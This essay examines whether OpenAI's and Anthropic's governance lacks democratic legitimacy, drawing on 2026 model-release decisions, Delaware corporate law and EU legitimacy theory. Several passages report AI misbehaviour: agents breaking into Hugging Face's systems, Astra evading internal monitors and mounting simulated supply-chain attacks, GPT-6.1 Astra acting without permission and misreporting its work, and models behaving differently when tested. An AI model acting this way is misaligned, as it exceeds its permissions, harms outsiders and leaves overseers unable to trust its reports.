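# The democratic deficit of private AI company governance

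## What AI companies decide and who inside them decides it

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known of these frontier AI companies, or labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They choose what to train, how to test it, how much danger is tolerable and who may use the result. These are formally business decisions, but a model that can break into well-protected computer systems affects people who never bought anything from its maker. Most of those people have no vote in the company and cannot remove whoever made the decision. Critics call this gap a democratic deficit. The argument centres on OpenAI and Anthropic because both have given part of the power over the business to people whose task is to protect a mission rather than earn a return. The public did not elect these people either. At OpenAI they are the board of a nonprofit, and at Anthropic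 they are a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Four decisions of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, explains that in tests Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

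Anthropic held the model back at its own discretion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards, but according to a footnote in the card, nothing in the policy required the restriction, and the company's assessment under the policy was that catastrophic risks remained low. It is harder to establish who inside the company made the decision, because its account of the release decision uses "we" throughout. The only office named there, the Responsible Scaling Officer, has the final say on how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment, which is a finding about risk and not a decision to release. Outside groups, some of them government organisations, tested the model for cyber, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks. Anthropic took their results into account, but testing the model did not amount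 to consenting to its release. Many of those shut out did not mind. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, called the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

In July, some of OpenAI's AI agents, models that use software tools and act without step-by-step direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which software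 rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.) OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to that commitment and noted that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The pause matched the rule only loosely. In August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and it made the formal finding on September 1. The pause covered one kind of training, and Astra work that already met the new security requirements continued. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face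 break-in as a reason, which is a separate matter from Astra's capabilities. Even if the rule is read strictly, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and specifies the standard that ends the halt.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the group's advice goes to leadership "for final decisions". The August announcement does not identify who ordered the pause or name any outside body that OpenAI consulted, though OpenAI promises to involve some later. On X, chief executive Sam Altman attributed the pause to capabilities "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", alignment being the work of making AI systems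 behave as people intend. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, had just concluded that it need not pause its most capable models so long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but no outside authority was responsible for checking.

In September OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, with limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and restricted its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The framework required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI itself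 judged that the safeguards met this standard. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of improper cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task, Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

Other evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to mount unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. These attacks reach victims through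 software they already trust. OpenAI also brought in outside testers, including the nonprofit SecureBio for biological risks and the firm Irregular for cyber risks. All of these groups could supply evidence, but OpenAI decided whether the remaining risk was small enough for the rest of the world to bear.

Then, on September 28, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model sometimes continued working without asking permission and did not always report truthfully what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Jain said the model did not quite meet a "bar", but neither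 account identifies a numbered threshold behind it, an outside party that OpenAI consulted, or the person who made the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company held the model back. It says the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which is softer wording than the framework's.

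No company needs a licence to pause a training run or shelve a product, and the two laws that bear most directly on the releases of Mythos Preview to partners and Astra to the public don't require a regulator's approval beforehand. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and it lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. Neither company cited any approval requirement when it announced these decisions.

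OpenAI covers its legal compliance in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it offers as its framework under the California law and as its public safety summary for the EU. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt rule, includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The companies were therefore mostly applying their own rules.

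### Shareholders, boards and those who control them

If "leadership" has the final say, it matters who can dismiss the leadership. That depends on company law, which for both businesses is the law of Delaware, the US state where a large share of American companies are incorporated.

A corporation is a legal person that owns the business and signs contracts in its own name. Its shareholders put in money or work and receive shares, which carry a claim on profits and, usually, one vote each. They elect a board of directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but they do not run the company. The board appoints and removes the chief executive and supervises management. In an ordinary company, executives therefore answer to directors, who answer to shareholders. Customers, neighbours and the general public have no formal role in this arrangement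 unless they buy shares.

Founders can raise money from investors and still keep control by issuing themselves supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founder holds 10 with ten votes each and investors hold 90 with one vote each. With 10% of the shares, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, which is enough to choose the whole board.

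Directors' main duties to the corporation and its shareholders are the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. If they meet both, a Delaware court will ordinarily not second-guess their decision under the business judgment rule, even if it turns out badly. This gives directors wide discretion, but on the usual reading of Delaware law, the directors of an ordinary company may look after outsiders only where doing so also serves the shareholders in the long run. A board that gave up a profitable product purely to reduce risks to outsiders would be in a weak legal position, at least if it acknowledged that this was its reason.

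A nonprofit corporation may earn money, but it may not give the surplus to the people who control it, and its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose. It has no shareholders to elect those directors, so they commonly choose their own successors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the company that builds OpenAI's models.

In a trust, trustees hold property or powers that they must use for the people or purposes named in a founding document. A family trust typically supports the children, who can take a bad trustee to court. Anthropic's trustees hold the power to elect a majority of the company's board.

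A safety framework has a much weaker legal status than any of these because it is a company policy that the company can rewrite. Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, two months before it released Mythos Preview to its partners. OpenAI announced in August, in the same statement as the pause, that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. California's law penalizes developers for breaking a published framework but lets them decide most of its content.

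### The public benefit corporation

Both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013 for businesses that want to make a profit and pursue a public purpose as well. The form changes what directors must consider. Under sections 362 and 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board must manage the company in a way that balances:

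- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct;
- the specific public benefit named in the company's charter.

If an intruder used an AI model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital would seem to fall under the second heading. On paper, then, these boards must consider outsiders for their own sake, which an ordinary board is not required to do.

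The statute does not weight or rank the interests. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is low, so the duty allows a board to withhold a model but seldom requires it to. A board that shelves GPT-6.1 Astra easily meets the standard, and the balancing duty gives it a good answer to an investor who complains about lost revenue. But a board that had released the same model, after reading the test results and recording its reasons, would very probably meet it too.

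Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the requirement is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, which only the founders and the largest investors could hold. After a listing, a modest fund or an organised group of small shareholders could reach $2 million. Axios reported in August that both companies were preparing for expected stock-market flotations, so more shareholders may soon be able to sue, though people who own no shares still could not.

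Under section 365, directors owe the hospital no duty merely because the company's conduct affects it or because it has an interest in the company's public benefit. The hospital might recover its losses under another branch of law, but it cannot ask a court to decide whether the board struck a proper balance. Nor does it have a right to the report on how the company has pursued its public benefit, which section 366 requires the company to give its shareholders at least every two years. The board and a majority of the voting shares can together turn the company back into an ordinary one, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

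OpenAI's leaders say that some of these choices belong to society. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of December 1, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. The company thinks society should decide how far AI may surpass them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Until someone settles those questions, executives and directors will keep making these decisions. They plainly have the legal power to do so, but it is unclear what, if anything, gives them the right.

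## What a democratic deficit is and how to test for one

Decision-makers are legitimate when they have the right to decide as well as the power, so others have reason to accept their decisions even when they dislike them. Political scientists refined their ideas about legitimacy in a long debate over the European Union, which also popularized the phrase "democratic deficit". The EU's defenders made a serious case for letting unelected people settle public matters, so its critics had to specify what the EU lacked.

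### The argument over the European Union

David Marquand, a British academic and former member of parliament, used the phrase in 1979 about the European Community, the EU's forerunner. The complaint is about how the EU makes law. The European Commission, whose members national governments nominate, proposes legislation. Ministers from the member states, sitting as the Council, then decide on it together with a directly elected European Parliament. In 1995 the legal scholar Joseph Weiler and his colleagues collected the usual objections into a "standard version". About a decade later Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, brought it up to date as five claims:

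- Ministers and officials take decisions in Brussels that national parliaments cannot properly supervise.
- The European Parliament is too weak to make up for this.
- Voters treat European elections as a verdict on their national government, so no election settles who leads the EU or what it should do.
- The EU is too remote and too unlike a national government for citizens to understand it.
- EU policy drifts away from what most voters want.

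The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, strengthened the Parliament, so the complaint about its weakness is now somewhat less convincing. The list also mixes faults in who takes part, such as a weak parliament, with faults in the results, such as policy drift.

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) used Abraham Lincoln's phrases "by the people" and "for the people" to distinguish input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, in which decisions should start from the preferences of those who must live under them. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, in which decisions should serve the common interest and deal with problems that individuals and markets cannot solve. Government for the people also must not abuse minorities. The two kinds of legitimacy can conflict, as when a rule that everyone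 must consent provides strong input legitimacy but may prevent any effective decision.

Input and output legitimacy don't cover the process between the public's demands and the final decision. Schmidt called the legitimacy of that process throughput legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010). It depends on whether officials work efficiently, explain themselves, let citizens see the relevant information and listen to organised groups. The long technical reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their models would count towards it. But in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt argued that good process cannot make up for flaws in input or output.

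These ideas come from the study of states and need some adjusting to fit a company. Scharpf asked why people have a duty to obey laws that the state can enforce, but nobody has a duty to use an AI model. He also described a problem that fits AI companies better. The German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France, where no voter had any say over the bank. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted intruder is in much the same position as the French worker, because it is harmed by the AI company's decision even though the company gives it no orders.

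### Why democracies keep some decisions away from voters

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone defended bodies that perform public functions without answering directly to voters or their representatives. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), he argued that governments create such bodies mainly to make their promises credible. An elected government holds office for a few years, and its successor can reverse any long-term policy it adopts.

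Suppose a water company is deciding whether to build a reservoir, and the government promises to allow prices that will repay the investment. Once the reservoir exists, politicians can win votes by forcing prices below the full cost, and the company cannot move its reservoir elsewhere. If the company expects this, it won't build. A regulator outside the politicians' day-to-day control makes the original promise more credible. Majone cites a historical account in which nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investment.

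Legislatures usually set up these agencies by statute, so elected representatives have chosen to limit their own power. Majone still wanted the agencies to face stronger accountability while keeping their independence. A company that gives trustees power over its board similarly makes a promise about safety harder to break under commercial pressure. But the company's founders choose both the promise and the people who will keep it.

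Andrew Moravcsik's *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002) went further in defending the EU, arguing that critics were judging it against an ideal democracy that no country has ever achieved. Compared with real governments, the EU looked tightly constrained. Its tax revenue was capped at about 1.3% of economic output, and its ordinary directives needed between 74% and 100% of the weighted votes in the Council. Elected national governments could recall their representatives at will. In Moravcsik's view, the EU seemed undemocratic largely because it specialised in jobs, such as central banking and constitutional adjudication, that national democracies also keep out of voters' direct control.

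Moravcsik gave three justifications for keeping them there. Most citizens reasonably choose not to study food additives or interest rates in depth. Courts must sometimes protect a minority from the majority. And an independent body can resist a well-organised lobby that would capture an elected one. In trade policy, for example, a few protected industries have strong reasons to campaign for tariffs, while millions of consumers each lose too little to organise against them. The EU might therefore be "more ‘representative’ precisely because it is, in a narrow sense, less ‘democratic’".

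Follesdal and Hix accepted much of this. They agreed that courts and food-safety agencies may work best away from party politics, at least once legislators have set the standards. They were even willing to suppose that EU policy came fairly close to what the average European voter wanted. But they objected that many EU policies create losers as well as winners, as when open trade hurts domestic producers, and that policy could match voters' preferences by coincidence. The subjects of a kind ruler may get everything they want, but they can't make the ruler stay kind or be sure that the successor will be.

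Follesdal and Hix also argued that voters work out what they want partly by watching rivals argue. Without an opposition that offers different leaders and policies, citizens cannot easily judge whether the present leaders could have done better. Moravcsik had observed that voters took little interest in the subjects the EU deals with. Follesdal and Hix answered that the lack of any contest might explain this. They also did not trust independent regulators to resist lobbies, since the industries they regulate lobby them hardest.

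In 2012, Majone wrote in *The Democratic Deficit and All That* that anyone familiar with the treaties would admit that EU decision-making fails basic democratic principles. The disagreement was about which standard to apply. Follesdal and Hix seem to me to have the stronger argument on reliability, because you can't predict from a record of good decisions what will happen when the decision-makers or the pressures on them change. That doesn't mean every public body needs its own election, but the exceptions they allowed, such as courts, still work under laws that elected politicians can contest.

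### Accountability without elections

When a body doesn't need to be elected, something else has to keep it in check. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they met it and penalise them if they did not. People disagree about who should have that right. On the participation model it belongs to those affected by the decisions, and on the delegation model it belongs to those who handed over the power. In a national election, voters belong to both groups. The groups differ at the World Bank, where the governments that fund the bank can force out its officials but the poor people who live with its projects mostly cannot.

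Delegation can also leave a lot of room for judgement. Grant and Keohane distinguish an agent, who should do what the principal wants, from a trustee, who should use discretion to serve the purpose of the office. A trustee may defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served its purpose. Nonprofit directors and trustees who are responsible for protecting an AI company's mission have this kind of discretion, but this defence works only if whoever created their office had the right to do so.

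Grant and Keohane found seven accountability mechanisms at work in world politics, where no global electorate exists.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Damage to a career | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff |
| Supervisory | States that oversee an international body | Limits on its powers, or loss of office for its head | The executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
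| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget | Governments that withhold UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from reduced authority to criminal punishment | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lost sales or more expensive capital | Investors who refuse to finance a government in a crisis |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Loss of cooperation and support | An independent marine body's check on Greenpeace's claims about Shell |
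| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Loss of prestige | Damage to American influence when the US acts alone |

The Greenpeace case shows that people with a public-spirited mission can still make damaging mistakes. In 1995 the group campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an oil rig and claimed that the rig held 5,000 tons of oil. By the time Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, Shell's reputation had suffered badly.

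The mechanisms in the table constrain companies less than their number suggests. Shareholders can discipline managers, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect them to object when the firm profits at outsiders' expense. States can supervise and sue the firms they charter, but beyond national borders firms face mainly market and reputational pressure. That pressure works best against consumer brands such as Nike, which campaigners attacked over its suppliers' working conditions. The hospital whose records were stolen can't boycott an AI company if it was never a customer.

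All seven mechanisms also operate after the event. The prospect of a penalty may deter a bad decision, but a penalty can't reverse a catastrophe. Checks and balances require a second body's cooperation before anyone can act, so they matter more than the right to punish someone later when a decision could cause irreversible harm.

### Five questions for any powerful body

The European debate and the work on accountability suggest five questions:

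1. Who authorised it? The approval should come from the people it will govern or their representatives, and it should cover the power in question. This is the input side of legitimacy.
2. To whom does it answer? Someone needs both the right to demand an explanation and a penalty to impose if the explanation is poor.
3. Who can contest its decisions? An outsider might do so in court, at a formal hearing or by campaigning for different leaders and rules.
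4. What does it publish? Outsiders need its evidence and reasons, as well as its conclusions, to judge what it has done.
5. Who can take its power away? Removing one member may achieve little if the remaining members choose the replacement.

The more a body's decisions affect the public, the stronger its answers need to be, so the answers don't simply add up to a score. A chess club's committee might fail on nearly every question without creating a democratic deficit, because its decisions hardly affect anyone outside the club. Publishing information also can't substitute for meeting the other requirements. As Grant and Keohane point out, transparency without standards and sanctions does not produce effective accountability.

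### Four bodies that voters do not choose

Democracies rely on many unelected decision-makers. Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* describes eight accountability mechanisms that democratic societies use, not all of them democratic in themselves. An unelected body should therefore be able to pass a useful test for a democratic deficit.

The Bank of England passes fairly easily. Its unelected officials can raise the cost of millions of mortgages, but Parliament gave the Bank control of interest rates in the Bank of England Act 1998, and the Treasury sets the inflation target. The Bank publishes the minutes of its rate meetings and each member's vote. If inflation misses the target by a wide margin, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the finance minister, and a parliamentary committee can question the governor in public. An opposition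 party can campaign for a different target. In an extreme emergency the Treasury can give the Bank orders on monetary policy, subject to Parliament's approval, and Parliament can amend or repeal the Act at any time.

The European Central Bank's authority is much harder for voters to take back. National governments and parliaments authorised the bank, but its mandate and independence rest on EU treaties, which the member states can change only by unanimous agreement.

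A constitutional court has broader protection because part of its job is to defy the majority. Grant and Keohane note that judges may have a duty to resist the people who gave them their power. In Germany, each chamber of the federal legislature elects half of the Federal Constitutional Court's judges by a two-thirds majority, for a single twelve-year term. Politicians cannot dismiss a judge for an unpopular ruling. If they could, the court could do little to protect minorities.

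The court does poorly if "to whom does it answer?" means "who can punish it for a decision?", but other limits partly compensate. It can rule only on cases that others bring, it hears both sides, and it publishes its reasons and often its dissents. Large majorities in both chambers can amend most of the constitution, though not its core principles. Whether these limits are enough depends on how much one fears majorities, and people who accept an independent court may still object to how much power a particular court has.

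English criminal juries are among the most widely accepted unelected bodies, even though they deliberate in secret, give no reasons, and can't be punished for their verdicts. A convicted defendant can appeal, but an acquittal is almost always final. Parliament makes the rules for choosing jurors, and officials draw them at random from the public, so no ruler or interest group picks a favourite. Each jury answers a narrow question about one case and then disbands. A body that held the same powers permanently, over everyone, and chose its own replacements would lack these safeguards.

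### The private foundation

A private charitable foundation is the hardest of the four cases, and the one that most resembles the bodies that oversee AI companies. A rich donor commits money to a public purpose and appoints a board of trustees to spend it. Like other nonprofit boards, it tends to fill its own vacancies, so the foundation can outlive its donor by centuries. If the endowment is large enough, the foundation doesn't need to raise money from anyone else.

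In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich argues that large foundations are hard to reconcile with democracy because they turn private wealth into public influence. A firm that makes unwanted products loses customers and a politician with unwanted policies can lose an election, but a foundation that funds bad education reforms faces neither risk. The people who depend on its grants also have good reason not to criticize it. Tax relief strengthens the objection because the public gives up revenue to support purposes the donor chose.

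Reich still defends foundations in part. Governments tend to fund what majorities want, so private donors can support causes and communities that majorities neglect. Foundations can also experiment with risky ideas over long periods, because they don't face elections or quarterly earnings reports. If a new way to teach reading works in twenty schools, a government can adopt it for the whole country.

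That defence works best when the foundation only runs the experiment, because an elected education minister can study the results from the twenty schools and ignore them. A board that approves the release of a hazardous AI model exposes the public to the risk before any minister has a choice. The foundation's freedom from voters and markets may help it take a long view in both cases, but in the second it is also deciding on the public's behalf.

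Grant and Keohane worry less about campaigning organisations than about states, because most of these organisations depend on donations and lack coercive power. Weak accountability becomes more serious as a group grows stronger. An endowed foundation does not need donations, and one that controls a very valuable company directs far more than a grant budget.

The legislature has authorised these bodies too, but only in the general sense that they exist under company, trust and charity law. The law that lets founders set up a trust gives them much the same permission as it gives a family passing on a house. It doesn't assign trustees the power to decide how much cyber risk strangers should bear, in the way that a statute assigns the Bank of England's officials the power to set interest rates. Self-appointed trustees get their authority only from the founders' document and a general freedom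 to make such arrangements.

The difference in revocability is smaller. Parliament can take back the Bank's power, and a legislature can restrict a private trustee's power by passing a new law. But those who oversee the Bank already have a mandate to review it, regular reports to read and recognised ways to intervene. A legislature that wants to restrict private trustees must first convince people that the matter is a public concern at all, and may then face claims that it has interfered with private property. The critics' charge is therefore stronger against a self-appointed body than against a central bank, even if the members of both are sensible and unelected.

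### Bad decisions and missing expertise

A democratic deficit does not imply that the trustees decide badly. Anthropic may have been right to keep Mythos Preview off general sale, and an elected government might have done worse, but someone who thinks so can still hold that the company lacked a public mandate to choose. A parliament with a full mandate can also make a terrible decision. The lack of a mandate and the quality of decisions are connected, however, if Follesdal and Hix are right that people who face no reliable correction are more likely to go wrong eventually. That is a prediction about future decisions, and a run of good ones would be some evidence against it.

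A lack of expertise is a separate problem from a democratic deficit. If OpenAI's directors didn't understand cyberattacks, the company could appoint directors who did, but that would give the public no more control. Specialists can estimate how often a model's safeguards will fail, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how many failures other people should have to tolerate in return for a useful product.

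The need for expertise does not show that a decision must stay in private hands. Majone himself doubted that expertise alone explains why politicians delegate, because legislatures hire consultants and write very detailed tax laws. They could also hire people who understand AI models.

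## The charge that no one elected the people who decide

Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic seldom set out their case step by step. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The companies' choices impose grave risks and large social changes on people who have not agreed to them.
2. People in that position are owed a say in the choices, or else deciders who answer to them.
3. Boards and trustees chosen by founders, or by one another, provide neither.
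4. No law settles the choices instead.
5. The companies' power over these choices is therefore illegitimate.

Most of the philosophical difficulty is in deciding what people are owed. The rest depends on facts about the companies and the law, many of which the companies' own leaders have supplied.

### What the founders have said

In 2016, less than a year after he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that the organisation was planning to let people across "wide swaths of the world" elect members of a board that would govern AI. He added that if he were an outsider he would ask, with an expletive, why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. Louise Liebeskind recalls the interview in The New Atlantis article *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*. When an ABC interviewer asked Altman in 2023 who should be responsible for ChatGPT's guardrails, he replied,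 "Society should," and imagined governments and trusted international institutions writing a document for AI developers to follow.

No such election has taken place. In May 2024, when OpenAI formed a safety committee that included Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted the 2016 promise in *Sam Altman, then and now* and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world" it mentioned.

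Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a blunter admission on *60 Minutes* in November 2025. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and offered this as a reason to regulate AI. He also said in the interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). The people who hold those jobs have not agreed to lose them, and most have no contract with Anthropic.

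On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. It expected disruption to jobs and incomes like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported.

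There are reasons to discount all this. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to put everything in. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists are common. Even so, Anthropic's risk section is long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Some critics suspect a different motive. After Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had stopped an AI-run cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was frightening legislators with "dubious studies" so that they would regulate freely downloadable models out of existence.

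But the claim that outsiders bear the risk doesn't depend on a forecast of extinction. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Outsiders could also suffer economic disruption without a model escaping control, because the disruption would follow from the product working as its makers intend.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic told investors a great deal about their own risks and everyone else very little about theirs. This is a little unfair, since the filing mentions the end of humanity, but the two groups are in very different positions. Investors who find the warnings too alarming can decline to buy the shares, but that won't protect them or anyone else from a catastrophe that the model causes.

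### Whether being affected gives people a say

The idea that people should have a say in what affects them has roots in the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in 1970, when he proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) attributes the idea's appeal to its simplicity. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) explains the intuition behind it, which is that having a say lets people govern themselves together and reduce the risks in their lives, while people without one are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control.

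Dahl was writing about governments, and the principle gives strange results when applied elsewhere. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The members of an orchestra conducted by Arturo Toscanini don't get a vote on whether he may retire, even if their livelihoods depend on him. A group that borrows a bus for a year and comes to rely on it still doesn't get to decide whether the owner takes it back.

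In each of these cases, the person who decides already has a right to the life, career or bus in question. So the examples show that being affected by a decision isn't always enough to give someone a say in it, but not that it never is. If OpenAI withdrew a chatbot that lonely people had come to depend on, the users would be in much the same position as the passengers on the borrowed bus. They might have a complaint, but the chatbot is OpenAI's. If an intruder used an OpenAI model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital would be in a different position, because owning the model gives OpenAI no rights over the hospital's computers.

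In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin identified a problem with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Suppose a vote is to decide whether a company releases a model. Releasing it may affect millions of people, while withholding it may affect only the company's staff and customers. The organisers would need to know the result before they could draw up the list of voters, but the result depends on who votes. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since almost anything could be on the agenda, that means giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

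*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading and concludes that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose, which was to define where one electorate ends and another begins. It also doubts that everyone affected should have an equal say, because some have far more at stake than others.

The idea of giving everyone a vote on AI companies' decisions has some basis, since Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and so names the whole world as the group whose interests are at stake. But no institution can collect the world's votes on a model release, and one might not help if it existed. Liebeskind asks readers to imagine a summit in 1712 at which Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, invites monarchs and peasants to decide how the world should use it. Hardly any of them could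 have foreseen the industrial revolution. As she points out, deliberation is slow, and people can't deliberate well about a problem they have not yet seen.

### People whom a body commands

A narrower principle would give a say only to people who must obey an institution's decisions. It explains why French citizens vote in France and foreigners affected by French trade policy don't. It would also give the public little claim to a say in AI companies' decisions, because Anthropic can't fine or imprison anyone for ignoring Claude, its AI model.

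Critics can reply that the line between a product and a rule is blurring. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that AI is becoming the lens through which citizens read, deliberate, remember and decide, and that a few private firms are writing the rules of this new system without them. The comparison with a constitution is loose, because someone who dislikes how one chatbot discusses politics can usually switch to another, or to a newspaper. It fits better where people have no choice, for example if a benefits office made claimants apply through an AI system. But the office would be imposing that requirement, and voters already have some control over the office.

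*Defining the demos* (2012) rejects defining the electorate by whose interests are affected. On this view, democracy is about people acting together, and the better question is which actions are permissible, whoever takes them. The critics should therefore ask for enforced rules rather than a vote. If a neighbour stores explosives in his cellar, the people next door want someone to enforce a rule that bans it, or at least limits the amount to what is safe.

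### Whether risk is different

All of Nozick's examples involve people who lose something they had no right to keep. A dangerous model raises a separate question, because most of the people it puts at risk may never be harmed. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that any full version of the principle must say whether it covers people whom a decision actually, probably or only possibly affects. Few people have a claim against a cautious AI company if a claim requires probable harm, but everyone has one if possible harm is enough. The possible-harm standard would also give everyone who lives near a road a claim against its drivers.

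Exposing people to risk can't always require their permission. Each driver slightly endangers every pedestrian, and no driver could get the consent of them all. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a more workable test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from traffic too, because they take buses and ambulances. Legislatures set speed limits, the police enforce them, and drivers must carry insurance for the damage they do.

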